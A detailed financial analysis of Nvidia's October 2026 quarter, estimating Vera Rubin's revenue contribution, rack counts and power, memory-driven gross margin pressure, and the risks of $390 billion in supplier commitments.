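The headline points of Nvidia's November release mention only that the NVL72 "has shipped". The $20 billion figure comes from Shilov's report on the results. It closely matches Kress's August forecast that Vera Rubin would make up about 20% of Data Center revenue, which Tom's Hardware calculated at the time as $19.9 billion.

Kress's forecast was for "Vera Rubin", a name Nvidia uses for both the whole platform and the rack. The $20 billion certainly includes the NVL72 and the processors, memory and switches inside it. It may also include smaller Rubin servers, Vera processors sold alone, Groq racks and the network between racks. Without a breakdown by product, readers have to judge how much these could add.

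Standalone Vera processors probably make up a small part of the $20 billion. Nvidia had begun shipping them to Oracle by August and was due to start supplying Amazon during the quarter. Their predecessor, Grace, brought in a little over $5 billion in the year to July, or about $1.3 billion a quarter. Even if standalone Vera sales were double that in their first months, they would make up only about an eighth of the total. Groq racks probably contributed even less, because on 26 August Nvidia still expected to start shipping them in volume "later this quarter".

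The biggest uncertainty is whether the $20 billion includes networking between racks. Nvidia may not count this equipment as part of Vera Rubin, because the same Ethernet and InfiniBand equipment can connect Blackwell racks. All networking, including NVLink, made up about 18% of Data Center revenue in mid-2025. If networking between racks is a similar share of Vera Rubin spending and the $20 billion excludes it, customers spent about $24 billion on Vera Rubin installations. If the $20 billion includes it, they spent about $16 billion on the computers.

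Shilov called the $20 billion a record debut, which is true in dollars. Nvidia reported $11.0 billion of revenue in Blackwell's first quarter of volume sales, the three months to January 2025. But Nvidia was much smaller then, and Blackwell made up a larger share of Data Center revenue in its debut quarter (31%) than Vera Rubin did (19%).

Higher revenue per machine also accounts for much of the difference. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue at $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion for Blackwell. At those rates, $11.0 billion of Blackwell would fill 0.44 gigawatts and $20 billion of Vera Rubin would fill 0.5 gigawatts. Vera Rubin's first quarter was 82% larger than Blackwell's in dollars, but only about 14% larger in electrical capacity.

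### Did Vera Rubin drive the record?

Coverage of the results often mentioned the record revenue and the new product together, and Blackwood reported that Kress linked the company's momentum to the first Vera Rubin shipments. How strongly the figures support that link depends on which comparison is used.

Vera Rubin made up 17% of total revenue. Its sales were equal to about a third of the $58.8 billion increase over the year, so most of the doubling came from products Nvidia was already selling. They were also equal to the entire $19.6 billion increase from the July quarter. Without Vera Rubin, both Data Center sales and total revenue would have been slightly lower than in July, at about $87.6 billion compared with $89.0 billion, and $95.8 billion compared with $96.2 billion.

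Nvidia might still have set a record without Vera Rubin, because customers who bought the new racks would probably have bought something else from it. Kress described cloud companies' Nvidia processors as fully used in August, and customers' forecasts implied that they wanted to double their purchases the next year. Many of them would presumably have bought more Blackwell racks if Nvidia could have made them.

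In August, Nvidia forecast total revenue of $108.0 billion, which Tom's Hardware took to mean about $99.4 billion for Data Center. Subtracting $19.9 billion for Vera Rubin leaves $79.5 billion for other Data Center products, $9.5 billion less than in the July quarter. Nvidia therefore expected sales of older Data Center products to fall by about a tenth as Vera Rubin began to replace them.

Sales of older products fell by only $1.4 billion. Vera Rubin's sales almost exactly matched the forecast, while sales of older products beat the implied figure by about $8 billion, slightly more than the $7.8 billion by which total revenue exceeded the company's forecast. The growth over the July quarter therefore came from Vera Rubin, but revenue beat the forecast because of older products, mainly Blackwell. Part of that excess may only reflect Nvidia's habit of forecasting cautiously.

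In August Kress expected most of the October quarter's growth to come from AI cloud companies and other smaller buyers, with hyperscalers' growth picking up later as the supply of Vera Rubin increased. Instead, hyperscalers provided most of the growth, adding $11.4 billion. Nvidia's figures don't show whether they bought more or less Blackwell equipment than in July, because that depends on whether their purchases of the new racks were below or above $11.4 billion.

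Many customers have a fixed amount of electrical power, so a Vera Rubin rack takes the place of a Blackwell rack that would have used the same supply. The half gigawatt needed to run $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment could instead have powered about $12.5 billion of Blackwell equipment. By this estimate, Vera Rubin added only $7.5 billion in sales, or 38% of the growth over the July quarter.

The contribution was probably higher. The estimate assumes that Nvidia could have supplied $12.5 billion of extra Blackwell equipment, but in August Kress described supply as the limit on the company's growth. Blackwell also uses HBM3e high-bandwidth memory while Rubin uses HBM4, so some of the parts in the new racks could not have gone into old ones. But memory makers have limited factory space, and making more of one type can leave less room for the other. The additional revenue was therefore probably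 between $7.5 billion and $20 billion.

### How many racks, and how much power

Nvidia's figures per gigawatt of capacity suggest a price of up to $7.2 million per rack. A gigawatt holds 400,000 Rubin GPUs at the product page's density and brings Nvidia up to $40 billion. That is up to $100,000 per GPU, and each rack holds 72 GPUs. The estimate includes networking and a share of the other equipment that Nvidia hopes to sell with the rack.

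The figure is slightly higher for one planned site. Kress estimated that a 4.25-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth, which OpenAI will use, could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or about $8.2 million a rack at $40 billion a gigawatt. As a low estimate, if 30% of the money goes on equipment outside the rack, the rack itself costs about $5 million.

The table divides $20 billion by each price. The two power columns use the 180 and 250 kilowatts a rack worked out earlier.

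| Price per rack | Racks | Rubin GPUs | Power at 180 kilowatts a rack | Power at 250 kilowatts a rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 4,000 | 288,000 | 720 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| $7.2 million | 2,800 | 200,000 | 500 megawatts | 690 megawatts |
| $8.2 million | 2,400 | 176,000 | 440 megawatts | 610 megawatts |

The middle row is the best single estimate, at about 2,800 racks, 200,000 GPUs and half a gigawatt. The top row applies only if the whole $20 billion was spent on racks. If 30% of it paid for other equipment, the remaining $14 billion would also buy 2,800 racks at $5 million each. The estimate would be too high if Nvidia charged its first customers more than its revenue per gigawatt implies, or if a large part of the $20 billion came from processors sold alone.

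200,000 Rubin GPUs could do the work of 500,000 to 800,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, because each has 2.5 to 4 times the performance. They would need half a gigawatt of power, about 6% of the 8 gigawatts of capacity that Nvidia expected AI cloud companies alone to have by the end of 2026. The other $87.6 billion of Data Center sales, at Blackwell's $25 billion a gigawatt, corresponds to about 3.5 gigawatts. Vera Rubin therefore made up 19% of the segment's revenue but only about an eighth of the electrical capacity that its products would fill.

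Buyers also have to pay for the sites. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion, including the $40 billion that goes to Nvidia. Half a gigawatt of Vera Rubin therefore needs roughly $10 billion of buildings, power equipment and other items from other suppliers. Buyers spend some of that money before the racks arrive.

Not all 2,800 racks were running by the end of October. Nvidia can record a sale before the buyer has assembled the rack, so some of the equipment was probably still in factories or in transit. Shipments began in August, at most 12 weeks before the quarter closed. Over 12 weeks, 2,800 racks is about 230 a week, compared with the 1,000 Blackwell Ultra racks a week that factories were producing in August 2025.

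## Gross margin, memory costs and prices

A Vera Rubin rack that sells for $5 million to $7.2 million costs Nvidia about $1.3 million to $1.8 million to make, if it earns the company's average gross margin. Nvidia expects that margin to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter, mainly because memory has become much more expensive.

### What goes into the cost of a rack

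Nvidia designs its processors but owns no chip factories. It pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make the processors and switch chips, and buys memory from other companies. It also pays for circuit boards, power supplies, liquid cooling, assembly and testing. Its direct costs also include warranty repairs and parts that it has bought but can no longer use.

Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown of these costs, but Blackwood pointed out that the parts of a rack have different cost structures. For a Rubin GPU, Nvidia pays for the manufacturing and keeps the profit on the design. It buys memory as a finished product, at a price that includes the memory maker's profit. Memory prices can also double or halve, while chip manufacturing prices usually change by a few per cent a year.

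The rack has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and up to 54 terabytes of slower memory. If both cost $1 more per gigabyte, the rack would cost up to $75,000 more to make, which is 1% to 1.5% of its selling price. An increase of $2 to $3 per gigabyte would cut the rack's margin by about three percentage points if Nvidia didn't pass it on to customers.

### The memory shortage

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory and most of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips, so the two products compete for the same factories and a shortage of one spreads to the other. 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*, a Chinese news brief on Nvidia's August earnings call, reports that the prices of both kept rising faster than expected.

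On that call, Colette Kress attributed much of the scarcity to AI data centre construction. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage because it uses roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte made displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

The prices Nvidia pays for memory are not public because memory makers negotiate large contracts in private, but Kress's comments show that they rose quickly. In November 2025 she said "input costs are on the rise" and aimed to hold gross margin in the mid-seventies through fiscal 2027, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a summary of the same call, singled out memory among those costs. By August 2026 she was describing "extreme pricing conditions in memory", according to FactSet's transcript. Prices had risen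 more than Nvidia expected, and she expected them to rise further in 2027.

The shortage also affected other buyers. Expensive memory weakened consumer PC sales, which held back Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue in the July quarter, as 郑 reported in *业绩超预期、首次提前一年给营收指引，英伟达盘后涨超4%* (2026). Meanwhile, operating profit at the memory maker SK Hynix rose by 557% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a July headline from Yicai, the Chinese outlet that published 郑's report. Some of that rise may come from larger sales volumes rather than higher prices.

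New supply arrives slowly because a memory factory takes two to three years to build and equip before it can produce much. Stacking the chips makes production harder, since one faulty chip can ruin a whole stack. Nvidia then has to test each manufacturer's stacks with its processors before it can use them in volume. Memory makers also have reason to be careful about expanding because they lost billions of dollars in 2023, when they had more capacity than customers wanted. Long-term purchase contracts like those Nvidia has signed reduce the risk of that happening again.

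Kress expected supply to limit Nvidia's growth until at least the end of fiscal 2028. More memory alone might not remove the limit. According to 郑, when an analyst asked in August which part of the supply chain was tightest, Jensen Huang replied that all of it was under strain.

### Why the October margin beat the forecast

In August Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 74.0% for the October quarter, plus or minus half a percentage point. The actual margin was 74.8%, above the top of that range and slightly below the July quarter's 75.0%. The 0.8 points above the midpoint added about $0.9 billion to gross profit.

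Nvidia attributed the small decline in gross margin from July to the early stage of Rubin production, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. New products often cost more at first because factories have to discard more faulty parts. Vera Rubin made up 17% of revenue. If the margin on everything else stayed at 75.0%, Vera Rubin's margin was about 74%, and the first racks would have been almost as profitable per dollar of sales as the products they were replacing.

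The reason gross margin beat the forecast is less clear. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a summary and partial translation of the November call, credits a favourable mix of products. A smaller share of Vera Rubin can't be the main explanation, though. Vera Rubin made up 17.3% of total revenue, compared with the 18.4% implied by Nvidia's August forecasts. For that shift to raise the company's margin by 0.8 points, older products would have needed a margin about 70 points higher than Vera Rubin's. Sales of more profitable versions of Blackwell may have helped, or Nvidia may have forecast cautiously.

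Another possibility is that the higher cost of memory took longer to appear in Nvidia's accounts than the company had expected. A company records the cost of a part when it sells the product containing it, which may be months after it bought the part. Nvidia's inventory at the end of October could cover about four months of direct costs at that quarter's rate, so it probably bought some of the memory in the machines it sold that quarter before the summer's price increases. The same delay would help explain why Nvidia expects its lowest margin in the January quarter.

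### The low expected in January

Kress told analysts in August that she was "resetting expectations" for gross margin. She forecast a low of 71% to 72% in the January quarter, followed by 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. The October result was unexpectedly good, but Nvidia kept the January range in November, according to TechPowerUp, and on that month's call Kress repeated that the January quarter would be the low and kept her forecast for fiscal 2028.

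Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue in the January quarter, so each percentage point of gross margin is worth $1.3 billion of profit before tax, or about 4 cents a share after tax. The table compares the two ends of Nvidia's margin forecast with a margin that stayed at October's level. It uses Nvidia's forecast of $11.0 billion for operating expenses. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Gross margin | Direct costs | Gross profit | Operating income |
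|---|---|---|---|
| 71.0% | $37.7 | $92.3 | $81.3 |
| 72.0% | $36.4 | $93.6 | $82.6 |
| 74.8% | $32.8 | $97.2 | $86.2 |

At the middle of the range, direct costs would rise by 27% from the October quarter while revenue rose by 12%. Operating income would grow by only about 6%.

The lower margin implies about $4.3 billion in extra direct costs, a rough guide to how much more Nvidia may be paying for memory. If memory makes up a third of direct costs and accounts for the whole $4.3 billion, its average cost to Nvidia would be about 39% higher than at October's margin. If it makes up half, the increase would be 26%. The true increase could be smaller, because Vera Rubin will probably make up more of January's sales and may cost more to produce while the factories making it are still improving.

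A margin of 71% to 72% would be close to Nvidia's non-GAAP gross margin of 71.3% in fiscal 2026 and below the 75.5% of fiscal 2025, according to the results Nvidia published in February. A one-off charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China lowered the 2026 figure. This time the cause is the higher cost of parts that Nvidia needs for every rack.

Nvidia's August release reported a gross margin of 75.0% in both the April and July quarters, so the margin for fiscal 2027 as a whole should come to about 73.9%. That would be close to Kress's aim of holding it in the mid-seventies, but the low at the end of the year makes the annual average a poor guide to later margins.

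### Higher prices in fiscal 2028

Nvidia plans to recover part of the lost margin by charging more. Kress said in August that margin would recover as "executed price increases" took effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027. "Executed" suggests that customers have already agreed to the increases. 钛媒体 also attributed the expected recovery to new, higher-margin products. In November Shilov reported that rising costs had prompted Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the year.

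The size of the price increases remains unclear. In August, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked what would contribute to the growth forecast for fiscal 2028, and assumed that some of it was pricing. Huang described demand and Nvidia's rising revenue per gigawatt in his answer, but gave no figure for prices.

The margin forecast implies a minimum price increase. A product that sells for $100 and costs $28.50 has a margin of 71.5%. To raise that margin to 72.5% with no change in cost, Nvidia would have to charge $103.60, or 3.6% more. If the cost rose by 10%, the price would have to rise by 14% to reach the same margin. Since Kress expects memory to become more expensive in 2027, the average increase is probably well above 3.6%, unless new products with higher margins account for much of the margin improvement.

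A company with such a high margin has to raise prices by several dollars for each extra dollar of cost to keep its percentage margin unchanged. For example, a machine that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make has a 75% margin. If memory adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by the same $5, its profit is still $75, but its margin falls to 71.4%. To keep the margin at 75%, it would have to charge $120.

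A gross margin below 75% in fiscal 2028 could therefore mean that Nvidia is passing on the full cost of memory without its usual markup. In the January quarter, however, costs will rise before the new prices take effect, so Nvidia will earn less on each machine unless a change in product mix makes up for it.

### Whether a margin above 70% can last

Customers' willingness to pay higher prices depends partly on how much they lose by waiting. According to 东方财富网, Kress gave the example in November of a one-gigawatt data centre with annual revenue of nearly $50 billion, whose operator could earn more than $10 billion extra by opening a quarter earlier. Nvidia's share of the spending on such a site is about $40 billion, so a 10% price increase would cost the operator $4 billion. On these numbers, the operator would do better to pay the increase than to wait three months for a cheaper supplier.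 But the revenue figure is Nvidia's assumption, and an operator with lower revenue would have less reason to hurry.

Rents for older chips are better evidence, because customers pay them. Kress said that customers were renewing long-term rentals of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, the Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen by more than 60% since its launch, while the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Customers were paying more for computing power even though the tokens it produced sold for less, which suggests that Nvidia could have charged more for its chips. However, the Hopper figure is a maximum, and cloud companies collect the rents.

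All of this evidence comes from a period of shortage. It shows that Nvidia can charge high prices while customers want more machines than it can build, but it is a poor guide to what happens when supply catches up. Even during the shortage, Nvidia has not fully protected its margin from the prices of memory makers, which also have few competitors and more orders than they can fill.

High margins also give large customers a reason to design their own chips. At $40 billion per gigawatt and a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia's gross profit on a gigawatt of Vera Rubin is about $29 billion. A customer with its own processor could keep some of that, but would have to pay for the design, the software and usually a development partner. It would also need high-bandwidth memory from the same three manufacturers, so the memory shortage limits how quickly it could replace Nvidia's products.

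Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest users of AI chips, were both designing their own while Nvidia was investing in the two companies. Huang replied that many such chips handle only inference for one cloud or service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's systems for every stage of AI work and in any cloud. Nvidia is nevertheless preparing for customers to use their own chips alongside its systems. In November it announced work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, to connect customers' own processors through Nvidia's rack technology, according to TechPowerUp.

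Companies may have reasons other than Nvidia's prices for pursuing these projects, such as wanting a chip that suits their own software or a second source of supply. Google began using its own AI chips in 2015, years before Nvidia's gross margin reached 70%. Still, competition could affect prices. In November, Kress expressed confidence in Nvidia's pricing but left open the possibility of adjusting it as competition changed, according to 东方财富网.

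Such an adjustment could be expensive because, as Kress also said, Nvidia charges all customers the same prices. Hyperscalers, the customers best able to design their own chips, bought $60.1 billion of Data Center products in the October quarter. A 10% discount for them alone would have cost Nvidia about $6 billion, but giving it to every Data Center customer would have cost almost $11 billion.

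## The $390 billion promised to suppliers

Nvidia buys much of its expensive memory under long-term contracts. At the end of October 2026, it had promised suppliers $390 billion for parts and manufacturing capacity it had not yet received, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that Nvidia expects demand to last, but it leaves the company with a large bill if demand falls.

### What counts as a supply commitment

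Suppose Nvidia agrees in March to buy $100 of memory for delivery in December. Until December, the $100 is a supply commitment. When the memory arrives, it becomes inventory, and Nvidia owes the supplier $100. When Nvidia sells a rack containing the memory, the $100 becomes part of its direct costs. If Nvidia pays $20 in advance to secure the order, it records the $20 as an asset called a prepayment.

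Supply commitments don't count as liabilities because the supplier hasn't delivered anything yet. At the end of July, Nvidia had $279 billion of supply commitments but only $91.3 billion of total liabilities, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia does record a liability once it expects to lose money on a commitment. In October 2025, it had set aside $2.77 billion for parts it had promised to buy but no longer expected to need, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of that quarter's filing on drops-154.pages.dev. Nvidia also had $3.5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements at the time.

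The $390 billion is Nvidia's commitment to buy from its suppliers and is separate from customers' orders, which are commitments to buy from Nvidia. A headline in Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* calls the $390 billion "Lieferverpflichtungen", a German word that usually means obligations to deliver rather than to buy.

The $390 billion covers only supply and capacity. secwatch.observer compares it with $279 billion in July, the "supply and capacity" line in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. That document lists cloud contracts, data centre leases, investments in other companies and capital spending separately.

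Some coverage combines these items into larger totals. In July, all of Nvidia's listed commitments plus the maximum value of its guarantees came to about $530 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* calls that whole total guarantees, but they made up only about a fifth of it. The headline also puts the quarter's rise in supply commitments at nearly $250 billion, when it was $160 billion. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) reached $581 billion for the same date by including $101 billion of equity in AI start-ups and cloud companies.

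Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers for October at $540 billion, which probably excludes the guarantees. Without them, July's total was $422 billion, and the $111 billion rise in supply commitments since then would bring it to $533 billion. If the $540 billion did include the guarantees, Nvidia would have had to shed about $100 billion of other obligations in three months.

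### From $50 billion to $390 billion in a year

The table shows supply commitments and inventory at the end of each quarter, in billions of dollars. The January figures come from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

| End of | Supply commitments | Rise in the quarter | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 | | $19.8 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 | $44.9 | $21.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 | $24 | $25.8 |
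| July 2026 | $279 | $160 | $31.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 | $111 | $39.7 |

Inventory doubled over the year, in line with revenue. Commitments to suppliers grew much faster, from about three times quarterly direct costs in October 2025 to more than 13 times a year later.

The changes in the table understate how much Nvidia signed, because commitments fall whenever a supplier delivers. In the October quarter, Nvidia's direct costs were about $29 billion and its inventory grew by $8 billion, so it took in roughly $37 billion of goods and services. Its commitments still rose by $111 billion, so it must have added nearly $150 billion of new ones.

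Memory makers raised their prices during the year, so part of the eightfold increase from a year earlier may reflect more expensive parts rather than a larger number of them. Nvidia also placed orders further ahead.

### What Nvidia is buying

Nvidia's commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the July quarter, which the company attributed primarily to memory purchases. The Korean news agency report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) linked the commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. If "primarily" means more than half, Nvidia added at least $80 billion of memory commitments that quarter, over three times its direct costs for the same period.

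Nvidia announced other agreements alongside its October results. The table lists them with the memory contracts, using details from *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, TechPowerUp's reprint of the company's release.

| Purchase | Suppliers | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Long-term contracts |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | No amount |
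| Advanced packaging | Amkor, SPIL | Nearly $3 billion for Amkor, including prepayments; "multibillion-dollar funding" for SPIL |
| Substrates | Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Kinsus to expand its capacity for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times |
| Final assembly | Foxconn | No amount |

Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries signals between them. The substrate is the small, many-layered board underneath, which connects the package to an ordinary circuit board. A shortage of advanced packaging or substrates can stop Nvidia from shipping a GPU even when it has the processor and memory.

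The amounts in the release account for only a small part of the $111 billion rise in the October quarter. Amkor's agreements total nearly $3 billion, and Nvidia signed some of them in July. Even if SPIL's funding were several times as large, most of the rise would have to come from elsewhere, probably memory and TSMC's chip manufacturing, for which the release gives no amounts.

Some of the new capacity is years away. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to have the added capacity in the third quarter of 2028. SPIL's expansion should be ready by mid-2029. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, so these projects can do little to relieve the shortage that the company expects to limit its sales that year. They are meant for products that come after Vera Rubin.

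### When the payments fall due

In August, Nvidia published a schedule for the $279 billion it had promised suppliers as of the end of July. Of that, $92 billion was due in the second half of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion later. About 96% of the total was due by January 2029.

Nvidia had committed to buy more than it needed for the sales it expected that winter. Its direct costs for the two quarters to January 2027 should be about $66 billion, $26 billion less than the $92 billion due to suppliers. The difference probably covers parts for fiscal 2028 and payments to reserve factory space. By the end of October, $8 billion of it had gone into inventory.

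The $390 billion looks smaller the faster Nvidia grows. Nvidia's direct costs were $29.2 billion in the October quarter, and at that rate $390 billion would cover them for three years and four months. Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth implies revenue of about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. At a gross margin of 72.5%, direct costs that year would be about $204 billion, and $390 billion would last just under two years. Both estimates are slightly too short, because direct costs include items such as warranty repairs that Nvidia doesn't buy under these contracts.

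To use up $390 billion of parts at the same margin, Nvidia would have to sell about $1.4 trillion of products. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress put the 2027 capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers at $1.3 trillion, which also has to cover buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. But Nvidia has more than one year to make the sales, and it has many other customers.

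The schedule makes the total look less alarming for fiscal 2028. As of July, $87 billion was due that year, about 43% of the direct costs that Nvidia's current forecast implies, so the company still had to order more than half of what it would need, minus any parts left over from the year before. The $100 billion due after January 2028 was riskier because Nvidia had not forecast its sales for that period.

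### How much Nvidia could cancel, defer or resell

Nvidia's annual reports have for years described two kinds of arrangement with suppliers. Some contract manufacturers buy parts to Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or change its requirements until it places a firm order, though it may have to pay costs the manufacturers have incurred. To secure scarce parts, Nvidia has also placed orders it can't cancel and paid premiums and deposits.

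The published schedule combines both kinds of orders. The October 10-Q should include a fuller note on commitments, but Nvidia hasn't filed it yet. The memory contracts are probably among the firmer ones, because a contract that Nvidia could easily cancel would give memory makers little protection against another glut like the one in 2023.

Nvidia is more likely to defer orders than to cancel them. It is one of the largest customers of most of these companies, and a supplier that hopes to sell it the next generation of parts has reason to accept later delivery. Deferral would spread out Nvidia's payments without reducing them. Nvidia would have less bargaining power with Amkor and SPIL, because it is paying them in advance or helping to fund their factories.

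Nvidia might be able to resell some of the parts. Ordinary DRAM would be the easiest to sell because many other manufacturers need it, although the contracts may restrict resale. High-bandwidth memory has far fewer buyers, mostly other designers of AI processors. A substrate made for one Nvidia chip is worth almost nothing to anyone else. If spending on AI fell sharply, Nvidia would have more need to resell parts, but other companies would be trying to sell the same ones and prices would drop.

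### Three earlier write-downs

A company has to write down parts when it no longer expects to recover their cost. The rule also covers firm orders for parts that haven't arrived, so a fall in expected demand can produce a loss on several quarters' purchases at once.

Cisco, the largest maker of internet networking equipment, is the usual example of the risk in such commitments. In 2000 its customers were ordering faster than it could build, so it committed to large purchases of scarce components. But many customers had ordered more than they needed, or placed the same order with several suppliers to see who would deliver first. When telecoms companies and internet start-ups ran short of money, those orders disappeared. In the three months to April 2001, Cisco's revenue fell 30% from the previous quarter, to $4.7 billion, and it recorded a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase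 commitments.

Nvidia made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in 2022. Demand for its gaming processors collapsed as the pandemic boom in PCs ended and people stopped buying the chips to mine cryptocurrency. Revenue fell 19% in the July quarter, and the company took charges of $1.34 billion, mainly for inventory. Its gross margin dropped to 43.5%.

The H20 charge in 2025 had a different cause. Chinese customers still wanted the chip, but in April the US government began to require a licence to export it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Its inventory provisions for the first nine months of that financial year were $3.6 billion, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the October 2025 filing, *nvidia 10 q q3 fy2025 november 2025* (2025). At least $0.9 billion of the H20 charge therefore seems to have covered parts that Nvidia had ordered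 but not received.

Nvidia had little success in salvaging the H20 parts. It first expected a charge of about $5.5 billion, and reduced it by reusing some materials. The next quarter, it reversed only $180 million of the charge, according to a footnote in its commentary.

The table compares each charge with the company's revenue in the same quarter. The last column applies the same ratio to Nvidia's revenue in October 2026.

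| Case | Charge | Share of quarter's revenue | Same share of $115.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, April 2001 | $2.25 billion | 48% | $55 billion |
| Nvidia, July 2022 | $1.34 billion | 20% | $23 billion |
| Nvidia H20, April 2025 | $4.5 billion | 10% | $12 billion |

In each case, the company had bought parts for sales it expected to make. Nvidia now has commitments worth more than three times its quarterly revenue, so a similar misjudgement could cost it more than the last column suggests.

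### Do the commitments prove demand?

The case for treating the $390 billion as evidence of demand is that Nvidia knows what its customers have ordered, wouldn't promise so much money without those orders, and can rely on the customers to take delivery.

Nvidia knows more about its orders than anyone outside the company. Kress said that by August it had purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud company and server manufacturer. She also announced that Amazon's cloud business would install two million more Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. At up to $100,000 of revenue per GPU, those GPUs could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion and use about $55 billion of parts.

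Kress also said OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing through 2030. At $40 billion a gigawatt and the same margin, they would require up to $132 billion of parts. The two customers together could account for nearly half of the $390 billion. That is an upper limit, because some of OpenAI's 12 gigawatts may already be running and some may be in Amazon's data centres.

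Nvidia's view of demand is less clear further ahead. For the following year, Kress cited customers' forecasts, which they can revise without breaking a contract. Some large customers had signed agreements for deliveries over several quarters, but Nvidia's commitments to suppliers stretch over several years.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that Nvidia wouldn't commit without orders. At a gross margin of 72.5%, Nvidia has good reason to buy parts that it may never use. Suppose $27.50 of parts goes into a product that sells for $100. Nvidia loses $72.50 of gross profit if it lacks the parts when a customer wants the product, but at most $27.50 if it buys the parts and has no customer. Buying them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a sale is better than 27.5%, or lower if Nvidia can resell or reuse some of the parts.

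A company following this rule would commit to more parts than it expected to need. The last few billion dollars of commitments would show only that its managers saw at least a one-in-four chance of using those parts. The real threshold is probably higher, since Nvidia also has to pay for storage and financing, and parts lose value as new generations replace them. An ordinary manufacturer with a 20% margin would need to be at least 80% sure of the sale, so the same commitment from it would be much stronger evidence of demand.

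Nvidia has other reasons to commit early. Memory makers and packaging companies want guaranteed sales before they build factories, and in a shortage they can insist on that guarantee. So some of the rise since April may reflect a shift of risk from suppliers to Nvidia rather than higher expected demand. Long contracts also leave less memory for competitors, including the hyperscalers that design their own processors.

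In some respects, Nvidia can rely on its customers to take delivery more than Cisco could. Many of the customers Cisco lost were start-ups and heavily indebted telecoms companies, whereas hyperscalers, which have large profits, bought just over half of Nvidia's products in the October quarter. Customers were also using the Nvidia processors they already had, and paying more to rent old ones. Idle equipment would be the clearest sign of over-ordering, and there was little of it.

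But a shortage encourages buyers to ask for more than they need, because they expect to receive only part of what they order. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling in the next year, while Nvidia could supply only about 70%. Neither side can tell how much of the excess demand was real until supply catches up. High use of existing machines shows that customers need the computers they have now, but it is little evidence that they will need those they have asked for in 2028.

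Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. Kress expected AI laboratories that need Nvidia's financial support to provide roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Their orders may be genuine, but they are weaker evidence of independent demand.

The commitments are therefore good evidence that Nvidia's managers expect very high sales and have committed a lot of money on that basis. They support the forecast for fiscal 2028 better than any forecast for later years, because fewer customers have made firm plans for those years and Nvidia is relying more on its own judgement. That judgement was poor in 2022, although at the time Nvidia sold gaming chips mostly through distributors and shops and knew less about the final buyers.

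### If sales fall 30% below plan

If revenue fell 30% short in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would take in about $519 billion instead of $741 billion. That would still be 23% more than in fiscal 2027, so this scenario represents disappointing growth rather than a collapse in AI spending.

The calculation below rests on five assumptions:

- Nvidia sells fewer machines, but prices and the cost of each machine stay as planned, for a gross margin of 72.5% before any charge.
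- Operating expenses are $50 billion, somewhat above the $44 billion that January's quarterly forecast implies for a full year.
- Before the shortfall, Nvidia had promised to buy all the parts it planned to use in the year, worth $204 billion.
- It can't cancel any of them.
- It adds no new commitments after October, and uses $37 billion of the $390 billion in the January quarter, which leaves $353 billion.

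Nvidia would need only $143 billion of parts for the lower sales and would have $61 billion left over. The table shows the result for different outcomes, in billions of dollars.

| Outcome | Charge | Gross margin | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales meet the plan | None | 72.5% | $488 |
| Sales 30% lower, surplus parts used later | None | 72.5% | $326 |
| Half of the year's surplus is worthless | $31 | 66.6% | $296 |
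| All of the year's surplus is worthless | $61 | 60.7% | $265 |
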